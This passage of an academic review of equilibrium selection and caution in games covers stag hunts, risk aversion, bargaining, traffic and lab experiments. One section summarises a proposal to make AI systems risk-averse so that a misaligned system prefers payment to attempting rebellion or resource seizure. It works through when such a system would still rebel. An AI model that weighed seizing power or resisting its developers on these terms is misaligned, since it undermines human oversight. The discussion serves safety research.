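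A hunter who estimates that a hare is worth more than 4 hunts hare, because a stag never pays more than 4. If the estimate is exactly 4, the partner's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and a partner with a higher estimate hunts hare. Stag is therefore worth at most ½ × 4 = 2, much less than the hare. Hare is also the better choice for a hunter whose estimate is slightly below 4. Both hunters can work this out, so they expect a partner with such an estimate to hunt hare too. This lowers the limit above which hunters choose hare, and the same argument applies at the new limit. Stag is worth at most 2 at each limit, so the range of estimates at which hunters choose hare extends down to 2.

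The argument also works from the other end. Below 0, stag is better whatever the partner does, and repeating the reasoning extends the range for stag up to 2. So hunters choose stag if their estimate is below 2 and hare if it is above. A hunter whose estimate is 3 knows that the hare is worth between 2.9 and 3.1 and that a shared stag would be better, but still hunts hare. The cutoff is 2 whatever the size of the error, and 2 is also the value at which the risk-dominant equilibrium changes from stag to hare. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved the general result for games with two players and two actions. As the errors vanish, repeatedly removing dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium.

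If all errors up to 0.1 are equally likely, it takes eleven rounds of reasoning to move the edge from 4 to below 3. With errors of up to 0.01, it takes about a hundred. That is a lot of reasoning to expect of two people, although they might learn the same rule from experience.

The hunters must also be unsure about something they share. Suppose instead that a hare is normally worth 3, but each hunter has a small, independent chance of finding one worth more than 4. "Hunt stag unless you find such a hare" is then an equilibrium if that chance is at most 25%. Van Damme and Carlsson think either model may be appropriate, depending on the situation.

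With more than two players, the theories start to give different answers. If three hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag, the global game switches to hare when a hare is worth more than 1.33, whereas Harsanyi and Selten's general definition of risk dominance puts the threshold at 1.53. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner proved in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* that vanishing errors still select a single outcome in a wide class of larger games, where a player's incentive to choose a higher action grows as others do the same. However, the outcome selected may depend on fine details of the errors.

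### Populations that make mistakes

Hunters can also reach the risk-dominant equilibrium without any of this reasoning. In one model, 100 hunters repeatedly meet in random pairs. Occasionally one of them reconsiders and chooses the best response to the population's current behavior, but with a small probability picks the other action by mistake.

If everyone hunts stag, 25 mistakes bring the share of stag hunters down to 3/4, where hunting hare becomes as good as hunting stag. If everyone hunts hare, it takes 75 mistakes to reach that point. With a mistake probability of 1%, the population spends about 10¹⁰⁰ times as long all hunting hare as all hunting stag. An outcome is stochastically stable if the share of time the population spends in it does not shrink to zero as mistakes become rarer. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob, and separately Peyton Young, showed in 1993 that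 in models of this kind only the risk-dominant equilibrium can be stochastically stable.

The long run can take a very long time to arrive, especially in a large population. At the same 1% rate, a population of 100 that begins with everyone hunting stag would need more than 10²⁷ reconsiderations before 25 of its members were hunting hare. In a group of eight, the equivalent threshold is two hare hunters, and reaching it takes about 1,600 reconsiderations. For a large group, history probably matters more than stochastic stability.

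So far every mistake has been equally likely, but under the noisy logit choice described earlier, mistakes that lose more points are rarer. A hunter who abandons stag when everyone else hunts it loses 1 point, and this loss falls to zero as the share of stag hunters approaches 3/4. The first hunter to abandon hare loses 3 points. Among 100 hunters, the mistakes needed to leave the stag equilibrium lose about 13 points in total, compared with 114 for the hare equilibrium. As the population grows, the ratio of these totals approaches 1 to 9, the same as the ratio of the products of losses.

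These explanations agree partly because, in a symmetric two-action game with risk-neutral players, each depends on which action is better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. But Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo found in 1996 that the payoff-dominant equilibrium can emerge if players copy whoever has been most successful instead of working out a best response.

### Adding an aversion to risk

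All the hunters so far have been risk-neutral. Now suppose that a hunter subtracts γ times the variance from the average payoff, and has to choose one animal or the other. Stag has an average of 4p and a variance of 16p(1 − p), while hare has no variance. With γ = 0.1, the hunter chooses stag if

4p − 1.6p(1 − p) ≥ 3,

which requires p to be at least 0.81 instead of 0.75.

| Weight on variance | How sure a hunter must be that the other hunts stag |
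|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 99.4% |

The required belief never reaches 100%. If the partner is certain to hunt stag, hunting stag pays 4 with no variance, so every hunter who prefers a sure 4 to a sure 3 also hunts stag. "Both hunt stag" therefore remains an equilibrium at any weight.

Other ways of modelling caution also favour hare. Pease and Whitmeyer (2023), in *Playing It Safe*, call one action safer than another if any increase in risk aversion widens the range of beliefs at which a player prefers it. For two actions against two possible choices by the other player, they reduce this to two conditions. The safer action must give at least as much as the other action when each is the wrong choice, and no more when each is the right choice. Hare meets both conditions. Hunting hare when the partner hunts stag gives 3, while hunting stag when the partner hunts hare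 gives 0. When both players hunt the same animal, hare gives 3 and stag gives 4.

Greater risk aversion can change which equilibrium is risk-dominant. In one of Pease and Whitmeyer's examples, cooperating pays $16 if the other player also cooperates and $0 otherwise. Holding back pays $7 against a cooperator and $8 against a player who also holds back. Mutual cooperation and mutual holding back are both equilibria, whether the players are risk-neutral or have a square-root utility of money. Risk-neutral players cooperate if they are at least 47% sure the other will, so cooperation is risk-dominant. With square-root utility, they need to be 68% sure, so holding back is risk-dominant.

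Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, put cautious players into the population model. They use the entropic measure from the previous section, and their formula for the required belief, applied to this stag hunt, is

(1 − e^(−3τ)) / (1 − e^(−4τ)).

It gives 79% at τ = 0.1 and 97% at τ = 1. Negative values of τ describe risk-seeking players. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that if one equilibrium has the higher payoffs and the other consists of security strategies, there is a single threshold value of τ above which large populations end up with the security strategies and below which they end up with the higher payoffs. In this stag hunt, with equally likely mistakes, the threshold is τ = −0.61, so only clearly risk-seeking players would settle on stag. That fits reports that risk-seeking learning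 programs coordinate more often on the better outcome. If the equilibrium with the higher payoffs also consists of security strategies, the population's attitude to risk doesn't affect which equilibrium it reaches.

Caution can thus remove a strict equilibrium, but it more readily raises the trust that players need and changes which equilibrium they are likely to reach. Removal is possible if players in the model can never be certain. With fixed trembles of 1% and hunters who may mix, as in the mean-variance equilibrium, hunting stag together stops being an equilibrium once γ exceeds about 3.1. Under strategic robustness, this equilibrium disappears even without trembles once δ exceeds 1/4, because moving more than a quarter of the partner's probability from stag to hare brings the value of stag below 3.

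### When the safe equilibrium is worse for everyone

In the overtaking game, more cautious drivers have fewer crashes. In the stag hunt, caution protects a hunter from hunting stag alone. Once two hunters trust each other, that risk is gone, and the safe equilibrium gives each of them a payoff of 3 instead of 4.

The loss can be larger. Hare is risk-dominant whenever it is worth more than 2, so risk-neutral hunters may give up nearly half of the 4 that each could have had from stag. Hunters who put a weight of 0.1 on variance value stag at 1.6 when their partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare, so they would settle for any hare worth more than that and give up as much as 60%. If ten hunters must all cooperate to catch the stag, then in the global game even risk-neutral hunters choose a hare worth barely more than 0.4 over a stag worth 4 each.

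One group's caution can also benefit another group. Mohammadi and colleagues simulate two populations of 100 that prefer different equilibria. Members of population 1 choose between a risky action, which pays 7 if population 2 matches it and 1 if not, and a safe action, which always pays 4. Population 2 gets 5 in the first equilibrium, where population 1 takes the risky action, and 6 in the second, where population 1 takes the safe one. If everyone is risk-neutral, upsetting the first equilibrium takes 50 mistakes and upsetting the second takes 34, so the long run favours the first. Once population 1's τ exceeds about 0.24, the long run favours the second, where population 1 gets 4 instead of 7 and population 2 gets 6 instead of 5.

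Harsanyi and Selten thought that rational players would avoid such losses. They ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, so their theory selects stag. But they admitted that their arguments for this ranking were not compelling, and people in experiments have often failed to coordinate on the better equilibrium. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), Harsanyi based the choice on the strength of each player's incentives instead, and van Damme reports that he no longer wanted to compare the equilibria's payoffs.

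Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that the hunters may fail to solve this problem even if they can talk first. Suppose a hare hunter gets 3 if the other hunts stag, but only 2 if both hunt hare. Someone who intends to hunt hare then gains a point by persuading the other to hunt stag. Hunters would therefore promise to hunt stag whether or not they meant it, so the listener learns nothing from the promise. In the table above, a hare hunter gets 3 either way and has no reason to lie, so a promise might be more credible.

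Seeing what the other hunter is doing may promote cooperation better than hearing about it. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies stag hunts in which every action takes preparation. Players observe each other's preparations imperfectly and can change their plans before acting. With small trembles, the probability of the payoff-dominant outcome approaches 1 in every equilibrium as scouting becomes more accurate and reduces payoffs less, even if the safe equilibrium is risk-dominant.

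## Theory: caution in conflict, shared work and traffic

In the stag hunt, hunters who fear each other's choices can both end up with the smaller prize. In other games, one player's caution may mainly benefit someone else, or two cautious players may both do better than two risk-neutral ones.

### When only one driver is cautious

Suppose driver A in the overtaking game prepares for any behaviour within a transport distance of 0.25 of what B actually does. Because 0.25 is more than 3/13, A always stays in lane. B is risk-neutral and knows how A drives, so B overtakes. They never crash, and A gets 0 while B gets 20.

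In the mixed equilibrium, two risk-neutral drivers both overtake in about 5% of encounters and average 3.85 points each. A's caution prevents the crashes but lowers A's own score, while B gains about 16 points. If B became equally cautious, each driver would get 5 points, which would be better for A but 15 points worse for B.

Milder caution can have the opposite effect. If A prepares only for a distance of 0.1, the game keeps both pure equilibria and a mixed one. In the mixed one, A is willing to randomise only if B's real probability of overtaking plus 0.1 equals 3/13, so B overtakes 13% of the time instead of 23%. A still overtakes 23% of the time, the frequency that makes B willing to randomise. Crashes fall to 3% of encounters, A's average rises to 5.85 and B's stays at 3.85. This is a weak reason to expect cautious drivers to gain, because B has no motive to overtake exactly 13% of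 the time, whereas an opponent who knows that a driver will always give way has a clear motive to overtake.

### Bargaining with a cautious opponent

Bargaining theory contains a similar result. John Nash proposed in 1950 that two people who must agree on a division, or else get nothing, will choose the division that maximises the product of their utilities. Two risk-neutral people split $100 evenly. If one of them is instead cautious, with a square-root utility of money, and receives x dollars, the product is √x × (100 − x), which is largest when x is $33.33, a third of the total.

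Nash's formula doesn't include the chance that talks break down, but that risk helps explain the result. Suppose each person can take $50 now or hold out for $60 and risk getting nothing. A risk-neutral person will hold out if the chance of a breakdown is below 17%, but the cautious person will do so only if it is below 9%. The person more willing to risk a breakdown therefore gets more of the money.

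Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when two people bargain over sure outcomes and follow Nash's solution, replacing one of them with someone more risk-averse never hurts the other. Roth and Uriel Rothblum found an exception the following year. If the agreement is a gamble that could leave the more risk-averse person worse off than no deal, the other may have to offer better terms to reach an agreement.

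### Making AI systems cautious on purpose

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes using this weakness by having AI companies train their systems to be risk-averse about the money and computing power they control. Some future system might pursue goals its developers did not intend and consider rebelling to get the resources it wants. If it is cautious enough, it will prefer a modest but likely payment to a risky attempt to seize everything.

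A risk-neutral system with a 50% chance of a successful rebellion would choose peace only if it received more than half of everything. The proposal's example of a cautious system has a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01w) for w dollars, which never exceeds 1. This system values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, and its certainty equivalents are those of the entropic measure with τ = 0.01.

Let c be the system's estimate of the chance that people will pay it as promised, and s its estimate of the chance that a rebellion would succeed. If an unpaid system and a defeated one both end up with nothing, it prefers to cooperate when the payment x satisfies

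c × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > s, or x > 100 × log[c / (c − s)].

With c = 51% and s = 50%, about $394 is enough. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. If the system is 90% confident in the promise, the sum falls to $81. If c is no higher than s, no payment is enough. The deal therefore depends much more on the system's trust in the promise than on the amount promised.

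Too much caution can make a system misbehave again. Suppose a system offered a 51% chance of $394 might also be able to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At a risk aversion of 0.01 it cooperates, but above about 0.07 it steals, because the near-certain $10 is then worth more to it than the offer. Risk aversion can be far lower than 0.01 without ruling out a deal. At 0.000001 a deal is still possible, for about $3.9 million.

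Perhaps the most serious of the objections Forethought discusses is that a system powerful enough to be nearly sure of winning would still rebel. A system guaranteed $800 would rebel only if it put its chance of success above 99.97%, but a much more capable system might be that confident. Forethought answers that less powerful systems will come first, and people could pay those to reveal their misaligned goals and help with safety research. Caution may also just postpone the conflict, since a cautious system would take its wages and wait, while a risk-neutral one might rebel early and fail, which would warn everyone.

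Another problem is that the utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound. A system that applied the same function to human welfare might refuse an instruction that would almost certainly do great good if following it would also slightly raise the chance of a catastrophe. Forethought therefore advises against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare.

Outsiders could also try to hire such a system, but its caution helps guard against this. If the system thinks a rival is 50% likely to keep its promise and the developer is 51% likely to pay a promised $394, it will choose the developer however much the rival offers.

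The proposal also depends on training that works in situations developers cannot safely test. They can offer a system gambles over a few thousand dollars, but not a real chance to take over. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instilled this kind of risk aversion in language models. Success varied across models, and the training also strengthened their preference for short-term reward.

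### A car and a family at the roadside

Caution on both sides can produce a better result than either a confident equilibrium or a deadlock. The pedestrian game of Lanzetti and colleagues, introduced earlier, shows how. If the car maintains its speed and the family crosses, the car's payoff is −50 and the family's is −100. The table shows how the equilibria change as both sides prepare for larger departures from expected behaviour.

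| Distance δ | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| below 0.03 | car maintains speed, family waits; car stops, family crosses; one mixed |
| 0.03 to 0.11 | car decelerates, family waits; car stops, family crosses; one mixed |
| 0.11 to 0.65 | car decelerates, family waits |
| 0.66 and above | car stops, family waits |

The first change comes from the car's caution. A car that allows for a 3% chance that the family will step out prefers to slow down. Slowing down lowers its payoff only slightly if the family waits, and once 3% of families cross, it gives both a higher average payoff and a lower variance than maintaining speed.

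The second change comes from the family's caution. Even when the car is expected to stop, a family that allows for an 11% chance that it drives on would rather wait, so the equilibrium in which the family crosses disappears. At 0.66, the car gives so much weight to the chance of the family crossing that it stops even though the family is going to wait.

Moderate caution removes the likely disasters and keeps traffic moving, but it also determines who goes first. The family, which previously crossed in one equilibrium, now always waits, while the car loses only some speed.

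### Coordination via robustification

In single-agent problems, preparing for the worst normally lowers the average result. Lanzetti and colleagues found games in which it raises the average for every player, an effect they call "coordination via robustification".

One example is an inspection game between a worker and an employer. The worker gets 5 for working, 10 for shirking unnoticed and 0 for shirking when the employer inspects. The employer gets 5 from uninspected work, 0 from inspected work, −5 from shirking it catches and −10 from shirking it misses. In the Nash equilibrium, the worker shirks half the time and the employer inspects half the time. The worker's average payoff is 5 and the employer's is −2.5.

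If both prepare for a distance of 0.2, the worker fears more inspections than actually happen, and the employer fears more shirking. The worker then shirks only 30% of the time, and the employer inspects only 30% of the time. The worker's average payoff rises to 5.6 and the employer's to −0.1. At a distance of 0.5, the worker never shirks, the employer never inspects, and both get 5.

Competition between firms gives a similar result. In a Cournot game, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output grows. Lanzetti and colleagues show that, with two firms in one market, a firm that prepares for a distance δ acts as if each unit cost it more to make. The extra cost is δ times the amount by which one more unit lowers the price. For example, if the price is $100 minus total output and each unit costs $10, the firm acts as if each unit cost 10 + δ dollars.

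| Who prepares for δ = 15 | A's output | B's output | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 30 | 30 | $40 | $900 | $900 |
| both | 25 | 25 | $50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| only A | 20 | 35 | $45 | $700 | $1,225 |

Each firm fears that the other will flood the market, so it produces less, which raises the price for both. The gain has a limit, and at δ = 45 profits are back to $900. In a simulation by Lanzetti and colleagues with four firms and three markets, every firm also cut its output and earned more.

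When both firms are cautious, the price rises by a quarter and the firms gain $200, but buyers lose $550 of benefit. A competition authority would object to the same outcome if the firms had agreed on it explicitly. Coordination that is good for the players in the game may harm people outside it.

The table also shows that a firm does badly if it alone is cautious, like the driver who always stays in lane. Both games involve strategic substitutes, meaning the more one player does of something, the less the other wants to do. A firm that fears high output produces less, which helps its rival, and the rival then expands. If both firms are cautious, each benefits from the other's restraint.

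Stag hunting is a strategic complement, since each player wants to hunt stag more when the other does. A hunter who fears that the partner will hunt hare also hunts hare, which hurts the partner. An arms race can work the same way, because a state that fears its neighbour's weapons buys more of its own. As a rule of thumb for symmetric games, mutual caution tends to help players when their actions are substitutes and harm them when their actions are complements.

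### Shared work

When people work together, their efforts are often substitutes, meaning that one person's effort makes the other's less necessary. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which each player's payoff is a shared reward minus a penalty for that player's own effort. The players follow the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, with risk measured by the entropic measure and some randomness in each player's actions.

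In one example, two robots push an object towards a target at distance a. Their efforts, a₁ and a₂, move the object a distance of a₁ + a₂. Both robots lose ½(a₁ + a₂ − a)² for missing the target, and each also loses half the square of its own effort. Risk-neutral robots push a/3 each, so the object stops a third of the way short. Each robot takes the full loss from its own effort but ignores how much that effort reduces the other's loss. Their combined loss would be lowest if each pushed 2a/5.

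With caution τ and random variation of variance v in each robot's effort, the average effort becomes

a / (3 − τv).

(The paper's main text prints τε instead of τv, where ε is the imprecision. The variance is ε/2, and solving the equations in the appendix gives the version here.) A cautious robot prepares for a partner that pushes too little, so it pushes harder. The results below are for a target at 30 and leave out a constant loss from the random variation.

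| Caution × variance | Effort of each robot | Where the object stops | Loss of each robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 24 | 90 |
| 0.86 | 14 | 28 | 100 |
| close to 1 | 15 | 30 | 112.5 |

Some caution brings the robots to the best effort, but more than that makes them overwork. The formula stops applying at τv = 1, because the entropic measure then assigns an infinite loss to the risk from the partner. If the partner's effort doesn't vary, caution has no effect, since this measure gives no weight to actions the partner never takes.

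Qu and colleagues prove that the shared reward always rises with caution in a wider class of games like this one. The reward must be a downward-curving quadratic function of the players' total effort, and each player's cost must be proportional to the square of that player's effort. The theorem applies only to equilibria with normally distributed efforts, and only at levels of caution where the risk stays finite. Their name for it, the "free-lunch" theorem, is generous, because the table shows that the robots can end up worse off even though the object gets closer to the target.

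The second theorem concerns free-riding, which means leaving others to contribute to a shared result. In the example, both players get 1 if at least one of them contributes and 0 otherwise, and each player who contributes loses 0.4. With imprecision ε = 0.2, risk-neutral players have three equilibria. In one, each player contributes 56% of the time. In the other two, one player contributes 88% of the time and the other 20%.

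The lopsided equilibria depend on the free-rider's confidence that the partner will do the work. A cautious free-rider imagines the partner stopping, which would leave both with nothing, so the free-rider starts to contribute. As τ increases, the two players' contributions move closer together. At about τ = 0.83, the lopsided equilibria merge with the symmetric one, and each player contributes 60% of the time.

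The theorem covers any two-player game of this kind with finitely many actions, a symmetric reward and the same costs for both players. If d is the difference between what the two players spend on effort, no equilibrium can have a difference greater than d once

τ > C / d²,

where C depends on the rewards, the costs and the imprecision. The guarantee is very loose. In the example C is about 2.5, so ruling out differences above 0.1 requires τ to exceed 246, although the lopsided equilibria are gone by 0.83.

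It is less clear that the players should want this, because caution makes the division fair but lowers the total payoff. Only one contribution is necessary, so it is efficient for one player to do nearly all the work. The lopsided equilibrium gives the contributor 0.55 and the free-rider 0.83, a total of 1.38. When each contributes 60% of the time, they get 0.60 each, a total of 1.20. Caution does protect against bad pairings, since two players who had both learned the free-rider's part would average only 0.27 each if they met.

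Lanzetti and colleagues study a game with the same payoffs and no imprecision. In its mixed equilibrium, each player contributes with probability 0.6 + δ. The average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.64 at δ = 0.2 and returns to 0.60 at δ = 0.4, where both always contribute. The two pure equilibria with a free-rider also last until δ = 0.4. With these payoffs, enough caution ends free-riding under both ways of measuring risk.

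### Route choice

Drivers choosing a route are usually playing a game of substitutes, because a road becomes less attractive as others use it. Adding a road to a network can make everyone slower, an effect called the Braess paradox. Lanzetti and colleagues give an example with two drivers and two main routes, one through A and one through B. Each driver's travel time is 14 if they take different routes, 19 if both go through A, and 20 if both go through B. If they can't agree on who goes where and so randomise, they average 16.7.

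A bridge from A to B then opens a shortcut. The shortcut takes 16 if the other driver goes through A and 17 if the other goes through B, but using it raises the other driver's time to 19 or 20. If both drivers use it, each takes 22. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver uses the shortcut 10% of the time, and the average time rises to 17.0.

A cautious driver worries most about the other driver using the short cut, which makes the short cut less attractive. If all routes count as equally far apart, neither driver uses it at δ = 0.1, and the average returns to 16.7. The improvement is small, and drivers who could agree to take different main routes would still save more.

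Caution about delays that other drivers do not cause can have the opposite effect. Evdokia Nikolova and Nicolás Stier-Moses, and later Thanasis Lianeas with them, studied networks with many drivers in which travel times vary at random. Each driver minimises the average travel time plus γ times its variance. The *price of risk aversion* is the total average travel time when drivers do this, divided by the total when they are risk-neutral, in the worst case. For traffic with one origin and one destination, they proved that it is at most

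1 + γκη,

where κ is the highest ratio of variance to average travel time on any road, and η depends on the shape of the network. If the network consists of roads joined end to end or side by side, η is 1. In more tangled networks it can grow to about half the number of junctions. The bound does not depend on how quickly the roads slow down as they fill.

Two parallel roads are enough to reach this bound. A highway takes 20 minutes on average with a variance of 40, however many drivers use it. A side road has no variance, but its travel time is proportional to the share of drivers using it, reaching 30 minutes if everyone does. Risk-neutral drivers fill the side road until it also takes 20 minutes, which happens when two thirds of them use it. With γ = 0.25, the highway seems as bad as a guaranteed 30 minutes, so every driver takes the side road and spends 30 minutes on it. Here κ = 2, so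 the price of risk aversion is 1 + 0.25 × 2 × 1 = 1.5.

The cautious drivers are no better off by their own standards either. In the risk-neutral pattern, the third of drivers on the highway would have had a trip they consider as bad as 30 minutes, and the rest would have had one as bad as 20 minutes. Each cautious driver who leaves the highway to avoid its variability slows down everyone already on the side road.

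These results mostly concern environmental risk. When drivers are so numerous that no single one matters, an individual's choice creates almost no risk for anyone else. Slumbers and colleagues point out that the analysis changes when there are only a few drivers and each one matters. For that case, Nikolova and Stier-Moses could show that a pure equilibrium exists when the risk comes from outside the game, but not when the drivers' own choices create it.

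### A shared resource that can fail

The two kinds of risk combine when several people use a resource that may collapse, such as a fishery. Ashish Hota, Siddharth Garg and Shreyas Sundaram analysed such games in 2016, with players who value gains and losses as prospect theory describes. As people invest more in the resource, it becomes more likely to fail, and if it fails they lose their investment.

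A simple version has two users. The chance of failure rises evenly with their total investment and reaches 100% at $1,000. If the resource survives, each dollar invested earns a dollar of profit.

| Weight on losses | Investments | Chance of failure | Average profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for both | $167 and $167 | 33% | $56 and $56 |
| 1 and 2.25 | $231 and $38 | 27% | $107 and $18 |
| 2.25 for both | $103 and $103 | 21% | $60 and $60 |

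When both users are loss-averse, this protects the resource and raises both profits, because users who weigh gains and losses equally invest too much. Their combined profit is highest when each invests $125 and earns $62.50. Loss aversion in only one user protects the resource less, because the other user invests more, offsetting much of the cautious user's restraint and earning most of the profit.

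Hota and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, such games have a single pure equilibrium and adding users makes failure more likely. They also find that failure is more likely when users differ in aversion to losses. If both users in the example weighted losses by 1.625, the average of 1 and 2.25, the resource would fail 25% of the time instead of 27%.

### Zero-sum games

Caution cannot produce a joint gain in a two-player zero-sum game. The kind of caution that Lanzetti and colleagues study does not even change the equilibria, because each player already faces an opponent who is trying to do as much harm as possible.

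The argument depends on measuring everything in average payoffs. Players who subtract variance can still change their behaviour. In Crawford's game with r = ½, A plays up a third of the time when both players are risk-neutral, for an average payoff of 0.333. If both players subtract the variance of each action separately, A plays up only 24% of the time. A's average payoff falls to 0.316, and B gains what A loses.

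## Experiments that put people and language models into games

Theory shows what cautious players would do, and experiments can test whether people are in fact cautious about one another. In a laboratory, an experimenter can set the payoffs, pay participants real money and change one feature of a game at a time.

### How groups end up with the smaller prize

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil published the best-known experiment on coordination in 1990. Their minimum-effort game is a stag hunt with many hunters and seven levels of effort. Each player picks an effort from 1 to 7 and receives, in dollars,

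0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort).

Each player gets $1.30 if everyone picks 7 and $0.70 if everyone picks 1. A player who picks 7 while someone else picks 1 gets $0.10. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone picks it.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 students, 107 in all, played ten rounds. In the first round, 31% chose an effort of 7 and only 2% chose 1. By the tenth, 72% chose 1, and the lowest effort in every group was 1. Fixed pairs did much better. In *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*, Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004) summarise this work as showing that pairs can coordinate efficiently, but groups of seven or more cannot if every member has to take part.

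The collapse can happen even if every player is risk-neutral. Suppose a player expects each of the others to pick either 7 or 1. Picking 7 then has the higher average payoff only if the chance that all the others pick 7 is above one half. The player therefore has to be more than 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of 14 others who choose independently.

In 2001 Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck compared three stag hunts that all require the same belief. The payoffs are in cents.

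| | Both hunt stag | Stag alone | Hare while the other hunts stag | Both hunt hare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 |
| Game 2 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Game 3 | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 |

In every game, a risk-neutral player should hunt stag only if at least 80% sure that the partner will too. The games differ in how much a mistake costs. Hunting stag when only 60% sure costs a player an average of 10 cents in game 1, 5 cents in game 2 and 3 cents in game 3. Groups of eight played 75 rounds with changing partners, and they settled on hare most often in game 1 and least often in game 3.

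Risk aversion predicts the opposite order, with players favouring hare most in game 3. With a square-root utility of money, a player needs to be 89% sure that the partner will hunt stag before hunting stag too in game 1, 92% in game 2 and 94% in game 3, because in game 3 even hare pays badly if the partner hunts hare. The participants seem to have responded instead to how much money a mistake would cost them.

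In 2021, Pedro Dal Bó, Guillaume Fréchette and Jeongbin Kim combined data from eight earlier stag-hunt experiments with data from a new one. More people hunted stag when a lower probability of the other player doing so was enough to make it worthwhile, even after controlling for participants' attitudes to risk. But risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose stag. In an earlier experiment described by Heinemann and colleagues, Schmidt and co-authors varied risk dominance and payoff dominance separately, and only the changes in risk dominance affected behaviour.

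### Putting a price on strategic risk

These experiments recorded only people's choices, so they don't show whether someone who hunts hare distrusts the partner or dislikes uncertain payoffs. To compare games with a lottery, Heinemann and colleagues (2009) gave 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona 40 choices between a safe sum, from €1.50 to €15, and an option that paid €15 or nothing. In ten of the choices, the uncertain option was a lottery with a two-thirds chance of winning. In the other thirty, it paid only if a third, two thirds or all of the other members of the participant's group also chose it. Groups had 4, 7 or 10 members, and nobody learned any results until the end.

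Most participants took the uncertain option when the safe sum was low and switched to the safe sum when it was high. The table shows the highest safe sum they turned down, on average. It includes results from a later session with smaller stakes, converted to the same scale, at a meeting of the high-IQ society Mensa in Cologne.

| The uncertain option pays €15 if | Frankfurt | Barcelona | Cologne |
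|---|---|---|---|
| a die gives 3, 4, 5 or 6 | €7.50 | €9.10 | €8.40 |
| a third of the others join | €9.10 | €11.10 | €11.50 |
| two thirds of the others join | €6.50 | €9.90 | €8.80 |
| all the others join | €4.50 | €8.70 | €6.40 |

People valued the easiest game above the lottery in all three cities, and the middle game above it in Barcelona and Cologne, so they did not avoid strategic risk in general.

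Ordinary risk aversion, as measured by the lottery, helps to predict who plays safe in the games. In Frankfurt, participants who accepted the lottery in one more of ten choices also took the uncertain option about 0.55 more times in each set of ten game choices, after controlling for age, gender, personality and the number of others who had to join. In Cologne the figure was 0.38.

Participants' choices also depended on their beliefs about what others would do, and many of those beliefs were wrong. Someone who values both the lottery and a game at €7.50 behaves as if the game had a two-thirds chance of success. On this basis, Heinemann and colleagues found that most participants underestimated the chance of success when a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it in the harder games. In the game with the most strategic risk, ten randomly chosen Frankfurt participants would all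 have joined only 2% of the time, even when the safe sum was just €1.50. A risk-neutral player should therefore never have taken the uncertain option, but the average participant took it in 2.7 of the ten choices.

Knowing how one group of people behaved was a poor guide to how another would behave. When a player who turned down a safe €7.50 needed four of the six others to do the same, the chance of success was 13% in Frankfurt, 68% in Cologne and 83% in Barcelona.

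### Attitude or belief

The safe sum in this method is part of the game. When it rises from €6 to €12, everyone in the group has more reason to take it, so the uncertain option also becomes less likely to succeed. Bruttel and colleagues therefore kept the game fixed and asked participants how much money they would accept instead of playing it.

The experiment involved 228 participants in Berlin, most of them students, and two games. In both, one action paid €20 or €15 and the other paid €25 or €5. In the stag hunt, players received the better of their action's two payoffs if they matched their partner. In the entry game, as in the overtaking game, they received the better payoff if they did the opposite of their partner. Participants chose an action, estimated how many of ten others would choose each one, and named the lowest sum they would accept instead of each action's uncertain payoff.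 They also named the lowest sum they would accept instead of lotteries with the same payoffs, some with known odds and others with unknown odds.

In the researchers' model, a person values an action at

(π + α) × u(better payoff) + (1 − π − α) × u(worse payoff) − δ,

where π is the probability the person gives to the better payoff and u is their utility of money, estimated from the lotteries with known odds. A positive α is optimism and a negative α is pessimism. A positive δ is a dislike of the source of the uncertainty, whatever the odds.

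| Source of the uncertainty | Median α | Optimists | Pessimists | Median δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lottery with unknown odds | 0 | 53 | 58 | 0 |
| partner in the stag hunt | −0.065 | 41 | 73 | 0 |
| partner in the entry game | 0.214 | 92 | 26 | −0.073 |

None of the medians of δ differs significantly from zero, so the typical participant had no general dislike of depending on another person. But someone who gave the better payoff a 70% chance would, at the median α, act as if it were 63.5% in the stag hunt and 91% in the entry game. (The table leaves out participants who gave inconsistent answers, who made up almost half of the sample. Including nearly all of them leaves the signs of α in the two games unchanged.)

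Equilibrium concepts with an imagined adversary assume pessimism, which fits the result for the stag hunt but not for the entry game. Overtaking has the structure of an entry game, so if that result carries over to the road, drivers may be too hopeful that the other car will give way.

Even so, 101 of the 126 participants with consistent answers chose the safer action in the entry game, which paid €20 or €15. Against a partner drawn from the same 126, that action earned about €16 on average and the riskier one about €21. Participants may have played safe because they wrongly expected their partners to take the risk, not because they disliked risk. An observer who saw only their actions could easily have mistaken that expectation for risk aversion.

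Other experiments differ on how many people dislike strategic risk. Bruttel and colleagues report that participants in a 2016 study by Ben Greiner gave up substantial sums to avoid depending on a partner, even when they thought the partner would probably act in their favour. In a 2011 study by Asen Ivanov, 32% of participants liked strategic uncertainty and 22% disliked it.

### Betrayal

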